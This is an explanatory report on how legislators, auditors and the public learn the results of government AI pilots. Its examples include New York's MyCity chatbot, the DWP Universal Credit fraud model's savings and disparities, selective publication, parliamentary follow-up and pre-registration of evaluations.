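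New York City kept its MyCity chatbot online for about two years after serious errors in its advice became public. The city launched the chatbot as a pilot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup tested it and received advice that would have led owners to break the law, for instance that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. The mayor, Eric Adams, defended the chatbot, saying the city could improve it while it was in use. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, moved to close it in early 2026 as he looked for savings in the city budget.

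Journalists had found those errors by typing in questions, which the city could have done before the launch. The pilot then continued for almost two more years. New York had never announced an error rate at which it would take the chatbot down, so it could treat each new wrong answer as one more thing to fix.

### The fraud model that stayed in use

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment. When the Department for Work and Pensions moved these requests online, fraud rose sharply. The National Audit Office estimated in 2020 that there had been about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

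The model was one of several responses. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how it has worked since it went into regular use in May 2022:

1. The model, which the department trained on past claims, scores each new request for the likelihood of fraud.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and sends the request to a caseworker.
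3. Caseworkers also receive a control group of other requests, and they do not know which ones the model picked.
4. The caseworker approves or rejects the request. Claimants may have to provide more evidence first.

The third step is a strength because it gives the department a permanent comparison group, which hardly any of the office-assistant trials had, and stops caseworkers from rejecting people just because a computer flagged them.

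The savings are small, at £4.4 million over three years according to the National Audit Office. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to the committee from the department's most senior official, attributes them to about 7,000 requests for advances that caseworkers rejected after the model flagged them. The two figures are consistent, since they imply a saving of about £630 per request and the average advance is about £570. But the department told the auditors that it could not separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analytics. It therefore could not show whether the savings, about £1.5 million a year, exceeded the cost of the model.

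The Department for Work and Pensions usually cites a different figure when it defends the model. According to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud as picking requests at random. But three times a low rate can still be low. The department estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of randomly picked requests were fraudulent, 22.5% of the requests the model flagged would be fraudulent and more than three quarters would be genuine.

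At that rate, caseworkers would have had to check about 31,000 flagged requests to reject 7,000, and the other 24,000 or so would have been genuine. If fraud is rarer, more genuine requests would have been held up. These are rough estimates, because the 7.5% is a share of money rather than of requests, and fraud levels may have changed over the three years. The typical delay was only one day, but people ask for an advance because they are short of money, and some also had to find extra documents.

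The department has also said the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud, but the dates fit that claim poorly. By 2021–22, the year before the model's regular use began, the department's estimate of this fraud had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million, even on a wider definition than the auditors had used. The estimate for 2024–25 was between £0 and £60 million. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen between those two years. Schofield himself attributed most of the improvement to the department's controls as a whole.

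The direct savings could understate the model's value if it deters fraudsters, or overstate it if other checks would have caught some of the 7,000 requests. Schofield acknowledged that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. This is a little surprising, because the random sample behind the threefold figure should give at least a rough estimate.

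### Which groups the model flagged

The department compared how often the model flagged each group with how often caseworkers then rejected the flagged requests. People aged 45 and over were more likely to be flagged than those aged 35 to 44, but their flagged requests were less likely to be fraudulent. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers rejected a similar share of flagged requests from both groups.

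The result for age is the clearer sign of a fault. The result for nationality is harder to read, as a made-up example shows:

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged and rejected | 2 | 4 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 20% | 20% |
| Genuine requests held up | 8 | 16 |

The model's flags are equally accurate for both groups, but it delays twice as many genuine requests from non-UK nationals. Amsterdam faced the same choice between measures with its welfare model and decided to equalise the burden on innocent people. The British department instead expects a group with a higher rate of flags to also have a higher rate of correct flags. Its model fell short on that test for both older claimants and non-UK nationals.

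The Department for Work and Pensions conceded that the model was not working as effectively as it expected, and promised to retrain it. It still concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that continuing was reasonable and proportionate. The short delays and the human decisions support that conclusion, but it is hard to judge whether a control is proportionate without knowing what it costs. The evidence on discrimination also has a large gap, because the department could test only age out of the nine characteristics that equality law protects. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others.

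In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees EU citizens' rights in the UK, reported on its own enquiries into the model (IMA, 2026). After officials showed it confidential information, it was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out the most direct kind of bias but does not explain the disparity, because a model can flag more foreigners by using other details that differ between the groups. Amsterdam's model did not use ethnic background directly either.

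### What came out, when and through whom

The results of the fraud model reached the public in pieces over several years:

- While the trials were under way, a minister told Parliament that there were "no plans to publish the results", because fraudsters could exploit them. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* reproduces the answer.
- In 2023 the National Audit Office described the model in its audit of the department's accounts. The department was also piloting similar models for claimants' living arrangements, self-employment, capital and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.
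- In July 2024 the department stated in its annual report that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns. It did not publish the analysis, although it had promised to after MPs raised the issue, as the Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* complained.
- In late 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page fairness analysis through a freedom-of-information request. It contained statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.
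- In June 2025, five months after the Public Accounts Committee had called for the 2024 results, the department briefed its members in private.
- In July 2025 the department published a new assessment, with the findings on age and nationality.
- In October 2025 the National Audit Office published the savings and reported that the cost was unknown.
- In December 2025 Schofield gave the committee the number of rejected requests, and the department published the model's transparency record.
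- On 10 July 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The committee published the letter on 3 September.

The department volunteered reassurance early, but most of the figures came out only because of auditors, MPs and a charity. When results are published this way, even specialists can lose track of them. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, called Schofield's letter the first public disclosure of figures on the model's impact, although the auditors had published the savings two months earlier.

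The transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, adds little. The department withheld 17 fields, saying the answers could help criminals. One of them covers how often it uses the model, although the campaign group Big Brother Watch had already given a figure of around one million people a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. Elsewhere in the record, the department mentions "measurable savings" but doesn't give the amount, which was already public and could not have helped fraudsters.

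Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments can redact these records for the same reasons they can refuse a freedom-of-information request, but that nobody can appeal against a redaction. The department also weakened its case for secrecy by publishing a fairness analysis in July 2025. It had withheld the similar 2024 analysis because it thought publication would make the model less effective.

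### Freedom-of-information requests as a source

In Britain, anyone can request documents from a public body, which should reply within 20 working days. Anyone unhappy with the answer can ask the body to review it, and then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 requests about automated fraud detection sent to the Department for Work and Pensions since 2018. The department fully answered seven and partly answered 24. The requests yielded 44 internal documents.

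In four cases, the department released documents only after the requester had complained to the regulator, and people who had asked for the same information without complaining never received it. The researchers also found three versions of one document with different redactions. What the public can find out about a pilot therefore depends partly on whether the requester knows the procedure and can spend months pursuing the request. Currie and Spring counted only requests made through one website, WhatDoTheyKnow, so journalists and charities that write to the department directly may fare better or worse.

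People also need to know what to ask for. Currie and Spring found that requests typically followed a mention of a new system in an official publication, most often the department's annual report. A-cubed and Aigent were easy to ask about because the department had publicly promoted them. A prototype that failed before anyone mentioned it in public would probably attract no requests. If a team stopped work without recording why, the department has no explanation to release.

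Freedom-of-information requests have produced some of the most useful evidence on government AI, including the code and documents of Amsterdam's welfare model and the early complaints about Medicare's WISeR trial. They are useful for checking a specific claim about a specific system, but they are a poor way to learn how pilots turn out in general, because people mostly ask about systems they have heard of or already distrust.

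### How publishing only successes inflates the benefit

Suppose that ten departments pilot the same AI assistant, and that each measures the time it saves per person per day without any bias. By chance and circumstance, their results differ. In minutes, they are:

−6, −4, −2, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10

Suppose ten departments pilot an AI assistant, and the average time saved is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 minutes per person per day. If only the three departments with the best results publish them, the published average is (6 + 8 + 10) ÷ 3 = 8 minutes, four times the true figure, even though each published result is accurate. If the government then buys the assistant for 10,000 staff, it will expect to save about 1,330 hours a day but will save only about 330.

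Just knowing that there were ten pilots would help a great deal. A sceptical reader could then assume that the seven unpublished ones saved nothing, which gives an average saving of 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 minutes. That is still slightly too high, because some pilots lost time, but it is close enough to prevent a bad purchase. An auditor who cannot get the unpublished results should therefore at least try to find out how many pilots were run.

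The problem is worse when pilots have fewer participants, because their results vary more by chance, so the best results lie further above the average.

Something similar has happened on a large scale with nudges, small changes to how a government presents a choice, such as rewording a reminder letter more simply. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, which covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

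None of these trials involved AI, and the comparison does not track the same nudges from academic studies into government use. Some of the gap arose because the units tested different kinds of nudge, but DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of it. An effect of 1.4 points still justifies the cost of rewording a letter. An AI tool with yearly licence fees would be harder to justify if its results fell similarly short of expectations.

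The nudge units could report unbiased averages because they had kept the results of every trial, including the unremarkable ones. There is no equivalent record for government AI pilots. Selective reporting could well be stronger among these pilots than in journals, which tend to reject null results, because a department that pilots an assistant decides for itself whether to issue a press release.

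### Why agencies scale tools without good evidence

A city may not act on good evidence from its own trial. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Linos, followed up 73 nudge trials in 30 US cities. The cities adopted the nudge in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The best predictor was whether the city had tested the nudge in a letter or message it already sent, rather than in one created for the trial. A change to an existing letter tends to stay in the template, while somebody has to decide to keep sending a new one.

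This study was not about AI either, and changing the wording of a letter is much simpler than adopting software. But if the same inertia applies, governments would tend to keep an assistant built into Word or Outlook whatever the evaluators found, and to drop a separate tool even if it was good. The closure of Redbox and Caddy fits that pattern, but it fits Murray's explanation equally well, since commercial assistants did improve a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

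Savings that ministers have already announced create a different kind of pressure. The Department for Work and Pensions planned to spend about £70 million on advanced analytics and expected to save around £1.6 billion by 2031, according to Tech Monitor's *DWP fraud and error AI is still in its infancy*. (UKAuthority gives £6.1 billion, apparently with the digits transposed.) The target covers the whole programme, and the only machine learning model in large-scale use by July 2025 had saved £4.4 million in three years, so nearly all the savings had to come from other tools. An official who recommended stopping one of them would have made the target harder to reach.

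Four more models were in development when the National Audit Office reported in October 2025, and the department expected to decide in 2025–26 whether to deploy them. They target larger sources of loss than advances fraud, such as undeclared savings and partners, so they may well save more. But the advances model is the obvious source of evidence on how the department's forecasts compare with its results.

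The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole of government. It criticises a "supposed £45 billion" in yearly productivity savings from going digital, and warns that such projections lead civil servants to believe over-optimism will be rewarded. A target can also help auditors by giving them a number to check, but only if somebody carefully measures the savings.

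When licences are free or discounted, agencies can put off considering what an AI tool will cost, which a pilot should help them assess. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) recalls that Microsoft offered US agencies a "free" security upgrade after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and sees the same pattern in the discounted AI deals that the Trump administration announced in 2025. In one of those deals, OpenAI offered each federal agency a year's use of its assistant for $1.

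Imagine a department gets 5,000 AI assistant licences free for 12 months, after which each costs £240 a year. It reports that staff like the assistant and that the trial cost almost nothing. When the free year ends, it has to find £1.2 million or take the assistant away from 5,000 people who have built it into their work. Most survey respondents in the British Copilot trial did not want to give Copilot up. By the end of the free year, the department has also trained its staff on one supplier's product and tested no other. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology companies.

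A free trial can still be a good deal for taxpayers, because it lets an agency test a tool at little cost and decide not to buy it. But the agency has to evaluate the tool at the price it will pay later, and ideally get that price in writing before the trial begins.

Departments can be reluctant to stop a pilot they have already spent money on, even though no decision can recover that money. Suppose a department has spent £2 million on a tool that costs £1 million a year to run and saves £700,000 a year. Every further year loses £300,000. But if the department stops, somebody has to explain the £2 million, so it is tempting to run the tool for another year in the hope that its results improve.

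The same reasoning can also favour keeping a disappointing system. The Department for Work and Pensions has already paid to develop its fraud model, so the decision now depends on whether running the model costs less than the roughly £1.5 million a year it saves. The running costs include the hours that caseworkers spend on genuine requests. Even if the development costs cannot be separated from a larger budget, the department could estimate the running costs by counting the referrals and timing a sample of them.

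## Audits and parliamentary inquiries: how findings reach legislators

The National Audit Office revealed how little Britain's benefit-fraud model had saved, and that the department running it could not say what it cost. The office is independent of the government and has a legal right to see the documents it reasonably needs from the departments it audits. Its findings usually go to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question the officials in charge and make recommendations. The government replies to each recommendation in writing.

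In March 2025 the committee recommended that the government set up a way to collect and share the results of AI pilots. The government agreed and set itself a deadline of May 2026. It has built part of what the committee asked for, but it is hard to tell from the published record how much.

### From a survey to a hearing

The recommendation stemmed from the National Audit Office's survey of autumn 2023, in which 70% of 87 government bodies were piloting AI or planning to. The auditors were examining how well the government had prepared for AI, so the survey measured interest in pilots but not what the pilots had achieved. The same share of bodies reported that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was holding them back, which may be one reason so few pilots had strong evaluations.

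The auditors published their report in March 2024. The general election that July probably explains much of the delay before the committee took up the subject. According to UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government*, a list of the inquiry's documents, the committee's inquiry dates from 31 October 2024. The chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, opened the hearing on 30 January 2025 with the 70% figure, which was more than a year old. A six-month pilot that began the day the auditors published their report would have ended four months before the hearing.

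The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) is a 58-question transcript. All three witnesses were officials, and two were permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments. They said things that officials rarely volunteer in a press release. Sarah Munby, who then ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), told MPs that the government's review of its own digital services was "not a good assessment". Cat Little of the Cabinet Office described "a lot of bottom-up organic growth" in the use of technology, which helps explain why nobody was collecting results centrally.

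The hearing also shows how quickly a committee can run out of time. In one session, members had to cover pilots, old computer systems, public trust, skills and suppliers. Rachel Gilmour MP asked how the government would oversee AI outside central government, for example in local councils. The chair thought they had more or less covered this and asked only whether the witnesses had anything to add. Before they could answer, Gilmour said "We know enough", and the chair moved on to procurement.

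### What the committee asked for

The Public Accounts Committee published its report, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), eight weeks after the hearing. It found little evidence of successful adoption at scale, and it found that DSIT had no systematic way of bringing together the lessons from pilots. Without one, departments risked paying to learn the same lesson several times. The committee welcomed the government's new guidance on evaluating AI and its plan to pilot an AI Knowledge Hub, a website for good practice, but did not think these were enough.

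It asked DSIT to create a way of "systematically gathering and disseminating intelligence" about pilots and their evaluations. It also asked DSIT to explain how it would identify AI products suitable for wide use and help other bodies adopt them.

The wording gave DSIT a lot of discretion. The committee did not specify who should receive the intelligence, so a website that only officials could read might comply. It also did not mention failed pilots. Evaluations can be negative, but the committee's stated aim was to support "the scaling of the most promising use cases", and a department with that aim will naturally look for successes to copy. Clifton-Brown had opened the hearing by quoting the prime minister on winning the global race in AI, and described the session as a contribution to that quest. The committee criticised the government's progress mostly because it wanted the government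 to go faster.

### A reply that agreed and narrowed

In June 2025 the government accepted all 13 parts of the committee's recommendations. In its reply on pilots, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it set a target date of May 2026, 14 months after the committee reported.

The committee had complained that nobody was gathering lessons from "all the pilot activity across government". DSIT instead described a process for gathering them from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of selected projects, some built by the government's own AI incubator. A minister later called the Exemplars "high potential" pilots. Starting with a manageable group is reasonable, since a central team can evaluate a few projects more thoroughly than hundreds. But if officials pick pilots because they look promising, the results will probably be better than those of pilots in general.

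DSIT also planned to look for the "common patterns that enable successful scaling". It could only identify them by studying failures too. If nine out of ten pilots that went on to wide use had an enthusiastic senior manager behind them, but so did nine out of ten pilots that departments dropped, then having such a manager would not explain why some pilots scaled and others didn't.

In the reply, DSIT also proposed to agree guidance with the Treasury on evaluating impact consistently, so that departments could "reliably access funding". This could have more effect, because a department that needs evidence to get money has a strong reason to collect it. The department also has a reason to make the evidence look good, so the Treasury would need to check the methods as well as the results.

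### Progress reports and letters

The committee can follow up on recommendations the government has agreed to. Twice a year the Treasury asks departments what they have done about them, as HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report* page explains, and the committee can recall senior officials if it is dissatisfied. However, departments report on their own progress, so the committee has to rely on self-reported evidence, much like anyone reading a staff survey about Copilot.

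Parliament published DSIT's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2025), dated 18 November, on 1 December. The passages quoted in PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) are about old computer systems. Emran Mian, Munby's successor, told the committee that DSIT would miss two deadlines in January 2026, one for measuring the cost of these systems and one for tracking the money set aside to replace them.

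HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report*, the government's full update to Parliament that December, listed the work on pilots as unfinished and still due in May 2026. Much of the entry repeated the June reply word for word. The main new information was that DSIT had turned lessons from the exemplars into guides and case studies and put them on the AI Knowledge Hub. The entry still described a proposal for wider adoption as "currently being developed", as the reply had in June.

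Other entries show that a count of completed recommendations is weak evidence of what departments have done. The committee had asked DSIT to set out publicly how it would deal with poor data and barriers to sharing it. The department marked this as "implemented" in December 2025 because it planned to publish the details in a roadmap, which did not come out until January. In a second letter, about an earlier inquiry, Mian used "closed" to describe a recommendation to write digital responsibilities into senior officials' letters of appointment. According to PublicTechnology, he added that the Government Digital Service (GDS), which is part of DSIT, was not monitoring whether departments complied.

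Mian wrote to the committee again in May 2026, the month the pilot mechanism was due, in DSIT's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), dated 18 May. A summary by Beyond the Vote, a website that follows Parliament, also titled *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), covers six recommendations. DSIT had completed one, on skills, and postponed the deadlines for the other five. This was the second delay for the two on old computer systems. The summary does not mention the recommendation on pilots. Since Mian was giving new dates for late work, the omission may mean that DSIT considered the pilot work to be on time, but this is weak evidence.

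The committee can get more information from a department by persisting. DSIT told the committee on 11 May that the skills recommendation was complete. Clifton-Brown wrote back on 16 June, and Mian (2026) replied four weeks later that digital, data and cyber specialists make up about 5% of the civil service and that the government wants 10% by 2030. He also admitted that the government had no clear forecasts of how many people with AI skills it would need. The exchange covered only skills, so the committee learned nothing from it about how pilot results are shared.

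### Whether a mechanism for sharing results now exists

The government has part of a system for sharing lessons between departments. Officials can find case studies and guidance on the AI Knowledge Hub, and anyone who works in the public sector can join a network called the AI Community of Practice. The government has also begun to publish general lessons. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026) acknowledges that moving beyond pilots had been "slow and resource intensive" and that teams kept meeting similar obstacles, including difficulty in showing early on that a tool was worth having. This supports the committee's worry about departments learning the same things separately.

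The committee's request was more demanding, because "systematically gathering" results implies that someone knows which pilots took place and asks for the findings of each. Neither the December progress report nor Mian's July letter describes a duty on departments to hand over results, or a central list of pilots that have ended. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes progress report* (2026) followed on 4 June, but even a status of "implemented" there would not prove that results were being gathered systematically, because DSIT had used the word loosely before.

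The government seems to have been unsure how well the sharing worked. *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (Dunton, 2026) reported in February that the Treasury had appointed a panel of outside experts, whose tasks include testing whether lessons from pilots are reaching the rest of Whitehall. The panel includes IBM and the London company Faculty AI. Both sell AI services, so they stand to gain if departments adopt AI faster.

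It is also unclear whether the public can read everything on the hub. The digital minister, Ian Murray, called it public in December 2025, but GDS's *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars* page calls it "intra-government". Murray later promised to use the hub to share the findings from four closed pilots. If only officials can read those findings, departments may avoid repeating mistakes, but MPs will not find out about the mistakes.

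The government most likely has a working channel for sharing good practice but no complete collection of pilot results. The committee could check by asking how many AI pilots ended in the past year and how many of those have findings on the hub.

In its June 2025 reply, DSIT also promised that departments would publish figures at least once a year on their performance, including their adoption of AI. The guidance for including these figures in annual reports has been delayed from June to December 2026. The figures may not help legislators much, because adoption figures alone would show which departments use AI most but not which of them benefit.

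### A question about successes and failures

While the committee waited, an MP asked DSIT on 5 December 2025 what the government was doing to showcase departmental AI pilots, including which tools departments were using, what safeguards were in place, and "what has succeeded or failed". The MP also asked for case studies that small businesses, charities and public bodies could learn from.

Murray replied ten days later, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the exemplars programme would share what works and what does not. He also pointed to the Knowledge Hub, the Community of Practice and the department's guidance on responsible AI. He did not name any pilot that had succeeded or failed, or any safeguard in a particular tool.

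He could have pointed the MP to several examples that were already public. The Home Office had published its trial of asylum summaries, including the finding that specialists rejected 9% of them. The Department for Business and Trade had reported which tasks Copilot did not speed up. Newspapers had covered the end of A-cubed and Aigent almost a year earlier.

Because the December question asked what steps the government was taking to showcase pilots, a list of programmes and websites was enough to answer it. A minister finds it harder to be vague about a number. When MPs asked the Home Office about its asylum trial, for example, they received the 9% figure. A narrower question might have asked how many AI pilots DSIT had ended since January 2025, what they were called, and whether it had evaluated each one. Ministers can refuse to answer if finding the information would cost too much, but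 a department should be able to list its own pilots cheaply.

Within five months, Murray did name four pilots that DSIT had closed, in his letter to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. All four had launched in January 2025, according to Global Government Forum, and may still have been running when he answered the earlier question. He also said that DSIT would continue to develop Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations.

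This was the start of the list the MP had asked for, but it went to the committee following the government's digital roadmap. Mian's letter to the Public Accounts Committee later in May referred to "considerable change" in the government's work on AI, and Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter mentions no closed pilots. The Public Accounts Committee had asked for lessons from pilots, but its members could have missed the closure of four of them unless they also read the other committee's correspondence.

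### Auditors in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits government programs for Congress, much as the National Audit Office does for Parliament. Its work is especially important for military AI because the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. In October 2026, GAO reported on ten uses of AI at the Pentagon. Four respondents told the auditors that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs.

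Ten uses are too few to describe the whole department, and these findings depend on what people told the auditors. But self-report is fairly strong evidence here, because staff have little reason to invent a gap in their own safeguards. If the people closest to a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it, any monitoring plan is probably poor. A form that records only whether a department has adopted principles for responsible AI would not have revealed this problem.

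GAO's strong legal powers do not guarantee an answer. In a September 2026 report, it described agencies that had given incomplete answers, or none, in an audit of their data practices. GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but lawsuits are slow and it has hardly ever brought one. It relies mostly on agencies' cooperation and on the embarrassment of being named in a report to Congress.

Each inspector general oversees a particular department or agency, has access to its records, and reports both to its head and to Congress. The inspector general responsible for the federal tax service published findings on the service's AI records in September 2026. Inspectors general are well placed to check such records because they can compare an agency's list of AI systems with its contracts and payments instead of relying on the agency's description of itself. Comparing the same tool across several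 agencies is a job for GAO, since each inspector general covers only one organisation.

### Comparing the routes

Legislators have several ways to find out what happened in a pilot, and these methods differ greatly in speed and in how much they uncover.

| Route | Speed | Depth | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | About six months from survey to report in the British case, and often longer | High, because auditors can see internal documents and spending | A legal right to records, which agencies can still answer slowly |
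| Hearing | Months to arrange, then answers the same day | Depends on how well members prepare and how much time they have | Committees can call for witnesses and papers, and recall officials |
| Written question | Ten days in December 2025 | A few paragraphs | By convention ministers reply, but they choose how much to disclose |
| Report required by law | Depends on the law, and often after the trial has ended | As good as the law's wording and the agency's data | A legal duty to report, often with no penalty for a thin report |
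| Leak | Immediate once someone has the document | Can be high on one point, usually without context | None |

An audit that starts after a pilot is unlikely to finish in time to affect the decision that follows it. More than two and a half years passed between the autumn 2023 survey and the date by which the government promised to act on it. Audits are more useful for changing the rules for later pilots, or for showing that a department scaled up a tool without good grounds. A legislator who has to vote on a budget next month would do better to ask a written question about one named pilot.

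The routes work best together. Australian senators, for example, followed up a hearing with a demand for the financial regulator's report on its blind test of AI summaries, and obtained it. British MPs could likewise ask each permanent secretary at a hearing for a list of completed evaluations, then request the ones that sound least successful.

When the law requires a report, nobody has to request it. The French committee on video surveillance had to report to Parliament whether or not the results suited the government. But a legal duty to report does not ensure that the data exist, and where the law sets no deadline for the report, as with Medicare's WISeR trial, legislators may have to vote before they see the evaluation.

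Leaks are the least dependable route, because someone has to take a legal and professional risk, and that person chooses what to release. A leaked slide showing a high error rate might come from an early version that the team later fixed. Still, a leak can reveal a pilot that no one outside the agency knew to ask about. Legislators can then use the other routes to get the full results.

### What auditors can check for themselves

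An auditor with access to the files can establish most of a pilot's history without expertise in AI and without relying on the agency's account. The files should show what the agency paid, who received the tool, whether officials wrote down success criteria before they saw any results, and which caveats they removed before briefing the minister.

Auditors can also redo a department's calculations to confirm that they are correct, but this does not make weak evidence stronger. With the survey data from the cross-government Copilot trial, they could reproduce the average saving of 26 minutes a day and see how it changed under other assumptions about the 12,885 people who did not answer. They could not work out how long the respondents' tasks would have taken without Copilot, because nobody measured it.

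For some systems auditors could produce new evidence of their own. Take the Home Office's finding that 9% of its asylum summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. If the department kept the summaries and the interview transcripts, auditors could draw 200 at random and ask independent specialists to check them. With a true rate of 9%, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points

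The auditors would expect to find about 5% to 13% faulty. That range is narrow enough to show whether the department's figure was roughly right, and to reveal the error if the real rate were 20%. Specialists would need several weeks to read two hundred long transcripts, but that is a small burden compared with the harm of introducing a faulty tool across the asylum system. If the supplier had replaced the model since the trial, the result would apply only to the old version.

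Auditors depend most on the agency when they want to know what the tool changed. The National Audit Office could report savings from the benefit-fraud model because there was a record of the requests that caseworkers had rejected. But there was no separate record of the model's cost, so the office could not report whether the model was worth the money. The Paris police kept no statistics on the surveillance software during the Olympics, so a later auditor would have had even less information.

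The law also restricts the National Audit Office, which may examine how well a department pursues a policy but not whether the policy is a good one. For example, it could report that a police force tested facial recognition without recording its mistakes, but it would have to leave Parliament to decide whether the police should be scanning faces at all.

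## Evaluation designs and disclosure rules that would serve oversight

Most proposals for making AI pilots easier to oversee apply before the pilot starts, because auditors cannot recover unmeasured baselines or unrecorded reasons years later. Several of these proposals are already official policy in Britain or the United States. Medicine has had similar rules for about two decades, so there is some evidence of how well they work and how often people ignore them.

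### Writing down in advance what would count as failure

Pre-registering an evaluation means recording its questions, measures and methods, with a date, before anyone has seen the results. Without such a record, analysts can choose among many results when deciding what to report. A survey that covers eight tasks, with three ways of measuring the benefit and two ways of treating missing answers, gives 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 possible headline figures. At the usual 5% significance level, about two would look like real effects even if the tool did nothing.

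Medical trials suggest how much it matters to register the main outcome in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when registration was required, only two did. Medicine changed in other ways over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

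In Britain, central government departments must enter every evaluation planned since April 2024, including evaluations of pilots, in the Evaluation Registry, which opened in March 2025. The rule appears in *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry*, from the Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. Departments must make the entry before they first collect data.

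*Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, guidance that Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink drafted for the task force in 2026, lists only four items for the entry: a title, the type of evaluation, a short description of what the department is testing and an expected publication date. An MP could learn from the entry that a department is evaluating an AI tool, but not what result would make the department drop it.

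That information belongs in the evaluation plan. Departments are supposed to date and archive the plan internally before the work begins, but they need to publish it only "where proportionate". The Government Office for Science's *Improving the transparency of scientific evidence* (2022) describes a stricter rule that required government researchers to publish their protocols and analysis plans in advance. As a compromise, a department can now email a dated copy to the task force. An auditor could then confirm that the department had not changed its criteria for success partway through, though the public could not.

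Jowell's old objection to published success criteria was that officials would hedge them until they meant nothing. Numerical criteria are harder to hedge, because a pilot can clearly miss a target such as "takes at least two minutes less per letter," whereas almost any result can be said to meet "improves efficiency." The plan also needs a limit at which the agency will stop the pilot. New York never set one for its business chatbot.

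An evaluation plan can set commitments in advance and still allow for changes. Blumenau and colleagues suggest "what if" rules, such as naming a second method of analysis to use if many participants drop out. Before the service began, the evaluators of the Health-Led Trials, which tested employment support for people with health conditions, published the outcomes they would measure. They later changed the design several times and described each change in an amendment.

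The United States has a looser arrangement. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) requires large federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer and issue a yearly evaluation plan. The plan sets out the main questions for each significant evaluation the agency intends to begin. Agencies have wide discretion over what counts as significant, so a small AI pilot can start and finish without appearing in a plan. The Act also sets no deadline for publishing the findings.

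### A comparison in proportion to the risk

The UK government's guidance on AI evaluations advises that many AI projects need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because they are untested and carry unusual risks. But not every prototype needs this much evaluation. J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, it sets out four levels of evaluation, the first of which tests only whether the AI behaves as intended.

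Usage logs and a short survey before and after the pilot might be enough to evaluate a tool that takes meeting notes. For a tool that drafts letters to benefit claimants, evaluators should use random assignment and a blind check for errors. If a model selects people for investigation, they should also measure error rates by group and find out what happened to the people it wrongly flagged.

Collecting a baseline is easy if the agency plans for it early. The UK government suggests changing the existing process's monitoring systems so that they collect the necessary data before the AI is introduced. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the tool has failed and propose reasons. For example, if caseworkers predict that they will stop reading the tool's drafts carefully, evaluators know to plant errors in the drafts and measure how many the caseworkers catch.

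Where a lottery is impossible, evaluators can sometimes use a cut-off score to make the comparison. Suppose an agency offers extra help to claimants whom a model scores at 70 or above. People who score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the help. The method works only near the cut-off, so it shows little about how the help affects people who score 95.

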